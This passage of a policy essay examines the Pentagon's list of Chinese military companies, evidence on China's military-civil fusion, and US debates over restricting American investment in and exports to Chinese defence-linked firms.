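The case is stronger for rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The monograph recommended that the Pentagon give priority to the Chinese companies that refine them and make the magnets. In 2025 Chinese limits on exporting these materials disrupted foreign carmakers and became a bargaining chip in trade talks with Washington. Beijing can clearly turn a commercial position into pressure, but it did so through export licences, which it can require of any exporter, with or without military ties. If the danger is this kind of leverage, a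 list of military companies is an odd way to address it.

### Boston's subway cars

The list goes back to Section 1237 of a 1999 defence law, which gave the Pentagon until March 2001 to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The department published nothing until June 2020, nine months after four members of Congress, two from each party, urged it to act. By May 2021 it had named 44 companies without explaining why it chose them, and Picarsic and de La Bruyère set out to document the companies' military connections.

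They sort the companies into three overlapping groups. The core group is ten state conglomerates that make China's weapons. One of them, AVIC, builds fighters and bombers, and in 2011 its subsidiaries bought the Minnesota aircraft maker Cirrus and the Alabama engine maker Continental Motors. The second group builds infrastructure and standards. It includes China Communications Construction, which built artificial islands in the South China Sea and has a subsidiary developing a $1 billion property complex in Los Angeles. The third group, the "military-academic complex", covers research and engineering. It includes Inspur, a cloud-computing company that has offices in California and agreed to work on defence technology with an institute of CETC, a state electronics conglomerate.

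Few people would deny that AVIC is a military company, but CRRC, a train maker that supplies cars for Boston's Red and Orange lines, is a harder case. The authors document that CRRC's 2018 annual report promises to implement the military-civil fusion strategy, and that in 2017 the company joined the state rocket and missile maker CASC and others in launching an investment fund for fusion technologies, from high-speed rail to aerospace.

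The authors infer the leverage over Boston from the city's need for CRRC's parts and servicing, an inference much like the one in de La Bruyère's 2020 testimony. They add that military orders keep CRRC's factories busy, which lowers its costs and lets it underprice competitors. But they give no figure for its military sales, so readers cannot tell how large this effect is. They also don't explain what Beijing would want from Boston. Withholding spare parts would annoy commuters and alarm CRRC's customers in more than 100 countries, while putting little pressure on the federal government.

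The annual report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a state company has a strong incentive to repeat the Party's current slogans. Kania and Laskai ask how much local bodies use military-civil fusion for branding while having little real involvement in it. They note that many Chinese funds announce the amount they hope to raise rather than the amount they have.

The argument is more persuasive about Africa, where China invests in mines and mineral processing and also builds railways. A supplier that controls the mine, the processing and the route to the coast can affect whether minerals reach the market.

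They also cite Beidou, China's alternative to GPS, as a network with both military and civilian uses. It guides military aircraft and shared cars, and they write that the military appears to direct it covertly. But the American military runs GPS openly, and Kania and Laskai count it among the great successes of American civil-military cooperation. Military control of a network that civilians use therefore does not distinguish China, and the monograph gives no example of Beijing using Beidou to coerce a foreign customer, which would.

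### Why a longer list would not be enough

Picarsic and de La Bruyère call the 44 companies "the tip of the iceberg". The companies they name as missing from the list include China Poly, which exports missile equipment through a subsidiary, owns the world's third-largest art auction house and has reported partnerships with Yale and the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They also name Beijing BDStar, which developed chips for Beidou and has a subsidiary with a research centre in Silicon Valley.

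Yet they do not want the Pentagon simply to add these names. Chinese conglomerates work through many subsidiaries, joint ventures and investment vehicles, and Beijing is good at repackaging old companies as new ones. Trying to catch every one could hold up the action that the list is supposed to prompt. They suggest concentrating on "organizing nodes" such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs research projects, invests in companies and is the largest shareholder in Sugon, a computing firm already on the list. For the rest, they propose four tests:

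- **Role in the system.** Some companies collect foreign technology and others apply it. The authors would target the appliers first, because they think these threaten American interests most directly.
- **Capital intensity.** The introduction includes this test, but the detailed proposal never explains it.
- **US exposure.** A company matters more if American or allied supply chains depend on it, as they do on Chinese rare-earth refiners.
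- **Technology.** Satellites, sensors and global logistics networks come first, because both armies and traders rely on them.

Putting companies that apply technology in China first fits the pair's general argument, but it may be poor advice for an American list, because those companies may have little American business to lose. Companies that collect technology in the United States need American partners and can lose them.

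The authors do not say how to weigh the tests against each other. CRRC has American customers and works in logistics, but subway cars are not a scarce technology and other manufacturers make them. The official has to judge whether CRRC should rank above a magnet maker. The lack of weights matters more because the authors, despite warning against endless listing, would extend the law to companies with no American operations, private funds with a fusion mandate, and firms that commercialize military technology.

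### The list since 2021

Congress had already widened the definition by the time they wrote. Section 1260H, part of the defence act for 2021, covers companies that the PLA owns or controls, as well as any "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. These contributors include companies with research ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, companies in a fusion enterprise zone, and any others the Secretary of Defense thinks appropriate.

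The change has made listings easier to defend in court. The smartphone maker Xiaomi challenged its designation under the old law, and a federal judge found no "substantial evidence" that China's military owned or controlled it. Defense News reported that the Pentagon removed the company in May 2021. The monograph, published that month, still includes it among the 44. Under the new law, a federal trial judge in 2025 upheld the listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, which makes drones. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments about DJI but found enough evidence that the company contributed to China's defence industry. AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, sued in 2024 and came off the list that December. Picarsic and de La Bruyère had welcomed its earlier designation.

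By January 2025 the Pentagon's list had grown to 134 companies. That edition added Tencent, which develops AI models and runs the messaging service WeChat. Earlier editions had added the facial-recognition companies CloudWalk and Megvii. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that included Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, and withdrew it the same day.

The Pentagon's list differs from the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. Picarsic and de La Bruyère complained in 2021 that the Pentagon's list had "no teeth on its own", though a separate executive order barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. Congress has since barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from June 30, 2026. From June 2027 the ban extends to their goods and services bought through other suppliers, with some exceptions. The new rule gives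 the list some force, but it doesn't set the kind of priorities Picarsic and de La Bruyère wanted, since it applies equally to a missile maker and a builder of subway cars.

### How far fusion has succeeded

Kania and Laskai wrote their January 2021 paper to correct American officials who spoke as if fusion were already complete. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had both said that Chinese law required companies to share technology with the military, but Kania and Laskai found no such law. China's legislature had put one on its agenda in 2012 and made little progress, which suggests that Beijing did not already have all the powers it needed. Companies can also delay complying with government requests. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it eventually gave them paper printouts.

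Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. Kania and Laskai add that Chinese specialists regard the United States as the most "fused" country and study how it became so. They see the Rapid Response Team in Shenzhen, for example, as similar to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

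The 2 percent estimate is evidence against Picarsic and de La Bruyère's broader view that China's commercial economy routinely serves the military. But their argument does not depend on a legal duty to share technology, and 2 percent of Chinese high-tech companies may still be more than the Pentagon could sensibly list.

Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took the other side in Foreign Policy's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*. She cited a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military, and a former CIA official's remark that Tencent helps the security services when they need it. She argued that China's existing capabilities and intentions matter more than the goals it has missed, because if this is an incomplete strategy, a successful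 one "could be catastrophic". Weinstein (2021) also defined fusion broadly in testimony that March, calling it "a holistic approach to national development".

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Kania and Laskai accept that the Party can make a company hand over a technology if it wants it badly enough, but they doubt that coercion can produce the routine cooperation among thousands of suppliers that modern weapons require. To gain leverage abroad, however, Beijing may need only to give one company an order at the right moment. Low participation in defence work is therefore a better objection to strong claims about inputs than to the claim Picarsic and his co-author make about outputs. Kania still thought fusion mattered. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that it might have most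 effect in newer fields such as space, the deep seas and AI.

McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, provide better evidence on inputs because they looked at contracts. They gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract details, and checked some of the results by hand. They found that 1,560 organizations had won at least one contract, and studied the 338 that had won two or more.

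State conglomerates and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led, filling 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 vendors were companies that reported no state ownership. These private vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of the private vendors were founded after 2010.

Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, and classified purchases are missing. The authors had to rely on what companies disclose about themselves, and they say many of the apparently private vendors almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. They also say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the pattern. CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), a summary of a later opinion article by two of them, omits that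 caution and describes China as "rapidly integrating civilian technological innovation" into its military through fusion.

The contracts largely support what Picarsic and de La Bruyère said about the list. CETC, CASC and the weapons maker NORINCO, all on it since June 2020, won more of the contracts than any other state companies, so the Pentagon was right to start with them. The vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions faced no US sanctions, and many are young companies that a list drawn up in 2021 would have missed. But the notices can't be used to test the claim about outputs, because they record what the PLA buys from a company, not what Beijing can extract from that company's customers abroad.

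## US money in Chinese military industry, and the countermeasures he proposes

Picarsic told the commission that advises Congress on China on March 19, 2021, that naming a company as military does little by itself if Americans can still buy its shares. He argued that American savings were flowing into China's military industry and that no US agency had made it a public priority to measure how much (Picarsic 2021, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

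### Why he thinks containment no longer fits

Picarsic puts Soviet foreign trade at around 5 percent of economic activity. China's trade has exceeded 30 percent of its GDP since the early 1990s, and by 2021 China traded more than the United States did with 128 countries. Washington could contain the Soviet Union partly because Moscow had isolated its own economy, but Picarsic writes that the Chinese Communist Party "does not contain itself." He adds that Cold War exchanges mostly took place in regulated areas where Washington could tighten the rules, while money now moves through private funds and supply chains that officials struggle to see.

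He gives no source for the Soviet figure, and 30 percent is not unusual, since America's own trade is usually about a quarter of its GDP. The comparison supports the modest claim that cutting China off would cost everyone more, but not his idea of asymmetric dependence, because it doesn't show who depends on whom. His evidence on finance is also out of date. He noted that China overtook the United States in 2020 as the top destination for foreign direct investment, but America regained first place in 2021, and by 2023 such investment in China had fallen to its lowest level in three decades.

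In his account, American investment may pay for China's military development, and it can bring Chinese partners close to American technology, infrastructure and data. It also gives investors a reason to resist restrictions, because their returns depend on Chinese industry doing well. Finally, he thinks foreign capital lowers China's "cost of empire", though he doesn't estimate by how much. The Soviet Union bore the cost of a closed system, whereas China might develop surveillance technology with investors' money and even profit from it.

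### From an index fund to a nuclear weapons laboratory

An index fund buys shares in the companies in a published index, usually in proportion to their size, without its managers judging each one. Picarsic's main example is Vanguard's Emerging Markets Stock Index fund, which many Americans hold in their retirement accounts. The fund had owned shares in Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker already on the Pentagon's list, and in China Northern Rare Earth, which was not on the list. It also owned shares in Lier Chemical, which mainly makes pesticides and chemical ingredients.

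Lier's controlling shareholder was Sichuan Jiuyuan, a holding company that, according to Picarsic, belonged to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. The academy does research for China's nuclear weapons programme and on directed-energy weapons. The Commerce Department already restricted exports to the academy, but the Pentagon had listed neither the academy nor Lier, so the fund could invest in Lier freely. Lier described itself as a "military-to-civilian company", took subsidies for military-civil fusion projects and advertised a partnership with Dow Chemical.

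The example shows that a blacklist of named companies can miss a weapons laboratory's commercial holdings. But it depends on the academy's ownership of Lier, which Picarsic documents thinly. His footnote gives only a company web address containing the academy's initials. He also does not give the size of Vanguard's stake, or say whether Lier passed profits up to the academy and whether those profits paid for weapons work.

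Buying shares also doesn't normally give the company money, as Ryan LaFond, who manages emerging-market portfolios at Algert Global, explained at the same hearing (transcript published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*, 2021). Most share purchases are trades between investors. The company gains indirectly if demand lifts its share price and lets it raise new money more cheaply. A small foreign stake in a pesticide maker probably produces little such gain, and would benefit nuclear weapons research even less.

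Another witness gave the sizes of some foreign stakes, though not for Lier. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Arnold (2021) found that Hikvision's largest foreign shareholder owned 0.5 percent of the company. Vanguard was the largest foreign shareholder in the chipmaker SMIC, with 0.84 percent, and in the speech-recognition company iFlyTek, with 0.22 percent.

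Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told the commission that Americans held nearly $55 billion in Chinese military companies at the end of 2020. By her figures, that was about 2 percent of the $2.3 trillion they held in all Chinese and Hong Kong companies. These are market values, so a holding can grow from $1 billion to $2 billion without the company receiving more money.

### IDG Capital and the guidance funds

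Picarsic's second example concerns private companies and government guidance funds, which steer money to industries Beijing favours. Arnold explains that the government sponsor typically puts in 20 to 30 percent and seeks the rest from companies and banks. By early 2020 officials had created 1,741 of these funds and raised $672 billion of the $1.55 trillion they hoped for. Picarsic accepts that American index funds do not invest in guidance funds, but he worries about Americans investing alongside them.

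IDG Capital, a venture capital firm, became known for backing the Chinese internet companies Baidu and Tencent. Its investors included the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, Texas public pension funds and a trust of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. IDG also backed ASR Microelectronics, a chip company that had announced plans to develop secure communication devices with an institute of CASIC, a state missile maker. Another investor in ASR, Shanghai Pudong Science and Technology Investment, runs a guidance fund.

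American charities and pensioners therefore had money with IDG, and IDG and a Chinese state investor had both invested in ASR, a company with defence plans. Picarsic concedes in a footnote that public records do not show whether the Shanghai investor used its guidance fund or some other vehicle. He does not say how much IDG put into ASR, how much of that money was American, or whether the devices reached the armed forces.

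This is still a better example than Lier. A venture investor usually buys new shares, so the company gets the money and may also get advice, technical help and introductions. Arnold thinks these extras matter more than the capital. He expects investment restrictions to be useful mainly when they also stop the transfer of talent and expertise that comes with the money.

An investment made alongside a guidance fund may still fail to give Beijing what it wants. Arnold reports that many of the funds raise far less than planned, leave money idle in bank accounts or duplicate one another. In 2016 one Chinese official complained that every province was "blindly trying" to create a biotech industry with these funds.

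American authorities later acted against several firms named in the testimony. The Pentagon put the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, another IDG investment, on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022. It added IDG itself in January 2024 and removed it that December. Picarsic had described IDG as an investor in military suppliers, not as a military company, so the removal does not refute him. In November 2024, Texas's governor told state investment bodies to sell their Chinese holdings. Sequoia, which Picarsic names as a backer of the drone maker DJI, announced in 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business.

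### How much American money matters

Robin Cleveland, the commission's vice chairman, asked Picarsic what was at stake, since the amounts in companies such as Hikvision "are not substantial". He replied that the sum invested was only part of it. American money makes capital cheaper for a Chinese military company and is no longer available to an American competitor, which he said "immediately doubles the value" in question. American backing also lends the company legitimacy, which helps it do business elsewhere. He conceded that all of this was difficult to quantify.

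His doubling claim is doubtful for index funds. If an emerging-markets fund had to sell Hikvision, it would probably buy more Taiwanese or Indian shares, not shares in an American camera maker. His point about legitimacy is more plausible, but he gave no example of a customer or partner who trusted a Chinese company because Vanguard owned its shares.

Arnold told the commission that American capital was "not currently a limiting factor" for Chinese technology. Between 2016 and 2020, foreign companies made 780 corporate venture investments in Chinese start-ups, 256 of them American, while companies from China and Hong Kong made more than 5,000. If Americans sold their shares, he expected Chinese or other foreign investors to buy them, and he thought Beijing would make up any serious shortfall in a company it considered strategic. Nikakhtar said that limiting capital would "absolutely slow"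 the growth of China's military industry, but she relied on the size of American holdings, which doesn't show that other investors would fail to replace them.

Arnold has the stronger argument on money. He still thought Americans should stop investing in companies that violate human rights, whether or not that slows China down. Picarsic could defend his proposals on similar grounds, since people may reasonably object to their pensions investing in an affiliate of a nuclear weapons laboratory, even if the holding is small.

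### Screening outbound investment

The United States has long reviewed inbound foreign investment. In 2021 Picarsic asked Congress to consider restricting outbound investment that directly supports China's military or military-civil fusion. In their July 2023 statement to the House select committee, de La Bruyère and Picarsic proposed screening outbound investment by sector, and named semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and biotechnology. President Biden signed an order on outbound investment two weeks later, but his officials had been preparing it for much longer, so the timing is not evidence that the pair influenced it.

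The resulting Treasury rules took effect in January 2025. They bar Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computers or the most powerful AI systems, and require them to notify the Treasury of some others. For AI, the prohibition depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train the system or whether it has a military or surveillance purpose. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and extended it to more technologies and countries.

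On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules under that law. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* lists the five sectors that Congress chose (chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems) and adds biotechnology. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the prohibition on AI would become much wider, barring Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The 2025 rules still apply because the proposal is not final, and the U.S. Department of the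 Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) invites comments until December 7.

The proposal would cover only some of the investments that worried Picarsic. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it covers investments above $50,000 but excludes many financial ones, including stock purchases. It would apply most naturally to venture deals like IDG's, and Vanguard could still buy Lier stock. The stock exclusion also matters for AI, because the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

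Separate rules cover listed shares. President Trump's Executive Order 13959, from November 2020, barred Americans from buying shares in companies on the Pentagon's list. A week before the hearing, a judge blocked the order's use against Xiaomi. Picarsic agreed, when asked, that such defeats would weaken support for restrictions, and said the remedy was to document each company's military ties more thoroughly from Chinese sources. In June 2021, President Biden changed the ban to cover companies on a Treasury list of defence and surveillance technology companies, which included Hikvision from the start. A Pentagon listing therefore no longer automatically bars Americans from investing in a company.

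### Disclosure, and Chinese money in American funds

Picarsic also wanted investors and companies to disclose more. In 2021 no law required Americans to report private investments that might support China's military. The duty to notify the Treasury now partly fills that gap. The 2023 statement calls for the Securities and Exchange Commission to make Chinese companies that raise money in the United States disclose in detail their ties to the state, the armed forces and the surveillance system. Its example is Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that listed in New York in February 2023 with help from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

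American law does not go that far. A 2020 act requires some foreign companies to disclose state ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards, but only when American inspectors cannot examine their auditors. It does not require them to disclose military work.

Critics of investment bans prefer disclosure to other measures. LaFond told the commission that disclosure could influence companies while reducing investors' diversification less than a ban would. Jim Talent, a commissioner and former senator, doubted that disclosure would be enough, because the firms that compile indexes had said they would not change their investments unless the government required it. His objection is strong for index funds, because their managers follow the index whatever a company discloses.

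The 2023 statement also covers Chinese state investors, who can put money into American venture funds and learn about the start-ups those funds back. Picarsic and his co-author report that a Shanghai guidance fund had invested in funds managed by Walden International, whose founder, Lip-Bu Tan, became chief executive of Intel in 2025. They want government reviewers to be able to examine such stakes, and to presume that money linked to the Party is a risk unless the recipient shows otherwise. When a commissioner suggested reversing the burden of proof in 2021, Picarsic agreed but admitted he had no concrete suggestion for how to do it. A presidential memorandum in February 2025 promised tighter limits on Chinese investment in American technology but did not adopt their presumption of risk.

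### Export controls and retaliation

De La Bruyère and Picarsic compare company-by-company export controls to whack-a-mole. They describe CXMT, a memory-chip maker that began in 2016 as a project in the city of Hefei with about 54 billion yuan of local money. It was in mass production by 2019, and in 2023 it still had access to technology that Washington denied to better-known companies. They recommend controlling whole sectors, based on the priorities in China's plans.

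American policy was already moving that way. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. In September 2025 it also tried to address hidden ownership by applying the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least half owned by one. This would have covered many structures like the weapons academy's, though perhaps not Lier, whose parent could control it with a stake of less than half.

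Beijing answered in October with far wider controls on rare earths. Under a truce the next month, each side suspended its new measure for a year. In January 2026 Washington also began reviewing, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip.

Witnesses at the 2021 hearing said little about retaliation, though one commissioner remarked that American investors were already afraid to criticize Beijing. The rare-earth episode suggests that the witnesses should have discussed it more. In his testimony, Picarsic asks for "a willingness to trade short-term reward for long-term advantage", but he does not estimate how much reward Americans would give up or say which measures to drop if China retaliates.

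### Trade status and allies

Since joining the World Trade Organization in 2001, China has had permanent normal trade relations with the United States, so its exports face ordinary tariffs without an annual vote in Congress. Picarsic wanted Congress to debate that status openly. When a commissioner asked him to elaborate, he described the debate mostly as a signal to American businesses, which he thought were expecting to wait out the national security concerns.

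The commission went further in November 2024 and recommended ending the status. Members of Congress introduced bills to do so, but none passed in 2025. In a 2024 study for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Hogan, McKibbin and Noland projected that revocation would raise American inflation and reduce output, and that Chinese retaliation would increase the losses. Those costs also make the debate a weaker signal to businesses, which have little reason to move their money if they doubt that Congress will act.

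Picarsic proposes working with allies through a new version of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which Western governments used to limit technology sales to the Soviet bloc until 1994. The new version would cover capital as well as technology, and its members would share information. The proposal is surprising from someone who thinks containment is out of date, though he is surely right that Washington cannot restrict both alone. LaFond said the effect of American restrictions depends on what other investors do. Arnold agreed, but warned that allies might accept only a narrower set of restrictions, and that Asian and European companies were not eager to leave China.

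US allies have taken only partial steps. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it did not ban those investments.

### Whom to target first

On investment, Picarsic's testimony puts organizations that apply technology ahead of those that collect it, the same order as in the monograph on the Pentagon's list. As an example, a commissioner contrasted a supplier of missile parts with a maker of lug nuts for army jeeps, and Picarsic agreed that missile parts should come first.

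The proposed AI rule has no such order of priority. It would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese photo-editing start-up that develops its own AI, just as it would bar them from investing in a company that writes software for missiles. This is closer to the sector-wide approach of the 2023 statement than to Picarsic's earlier advice.

A broad rule has practical advantages. Nikakhtar warned that the government could not investigate every transaction, since it had two hands and China had "100 tentacles", and suggested drawing a red line instead. A ban on a whole sector is simpler to enforce and harder to evade with a new subsidiary, but it also blocks more harmless deals. Arnold feared serious losses for American investors, and LaFond asked how much of a steelmaker's output would have to go into tanks before the company became a security threat. Picarsic sets no such threshold in his testimony.
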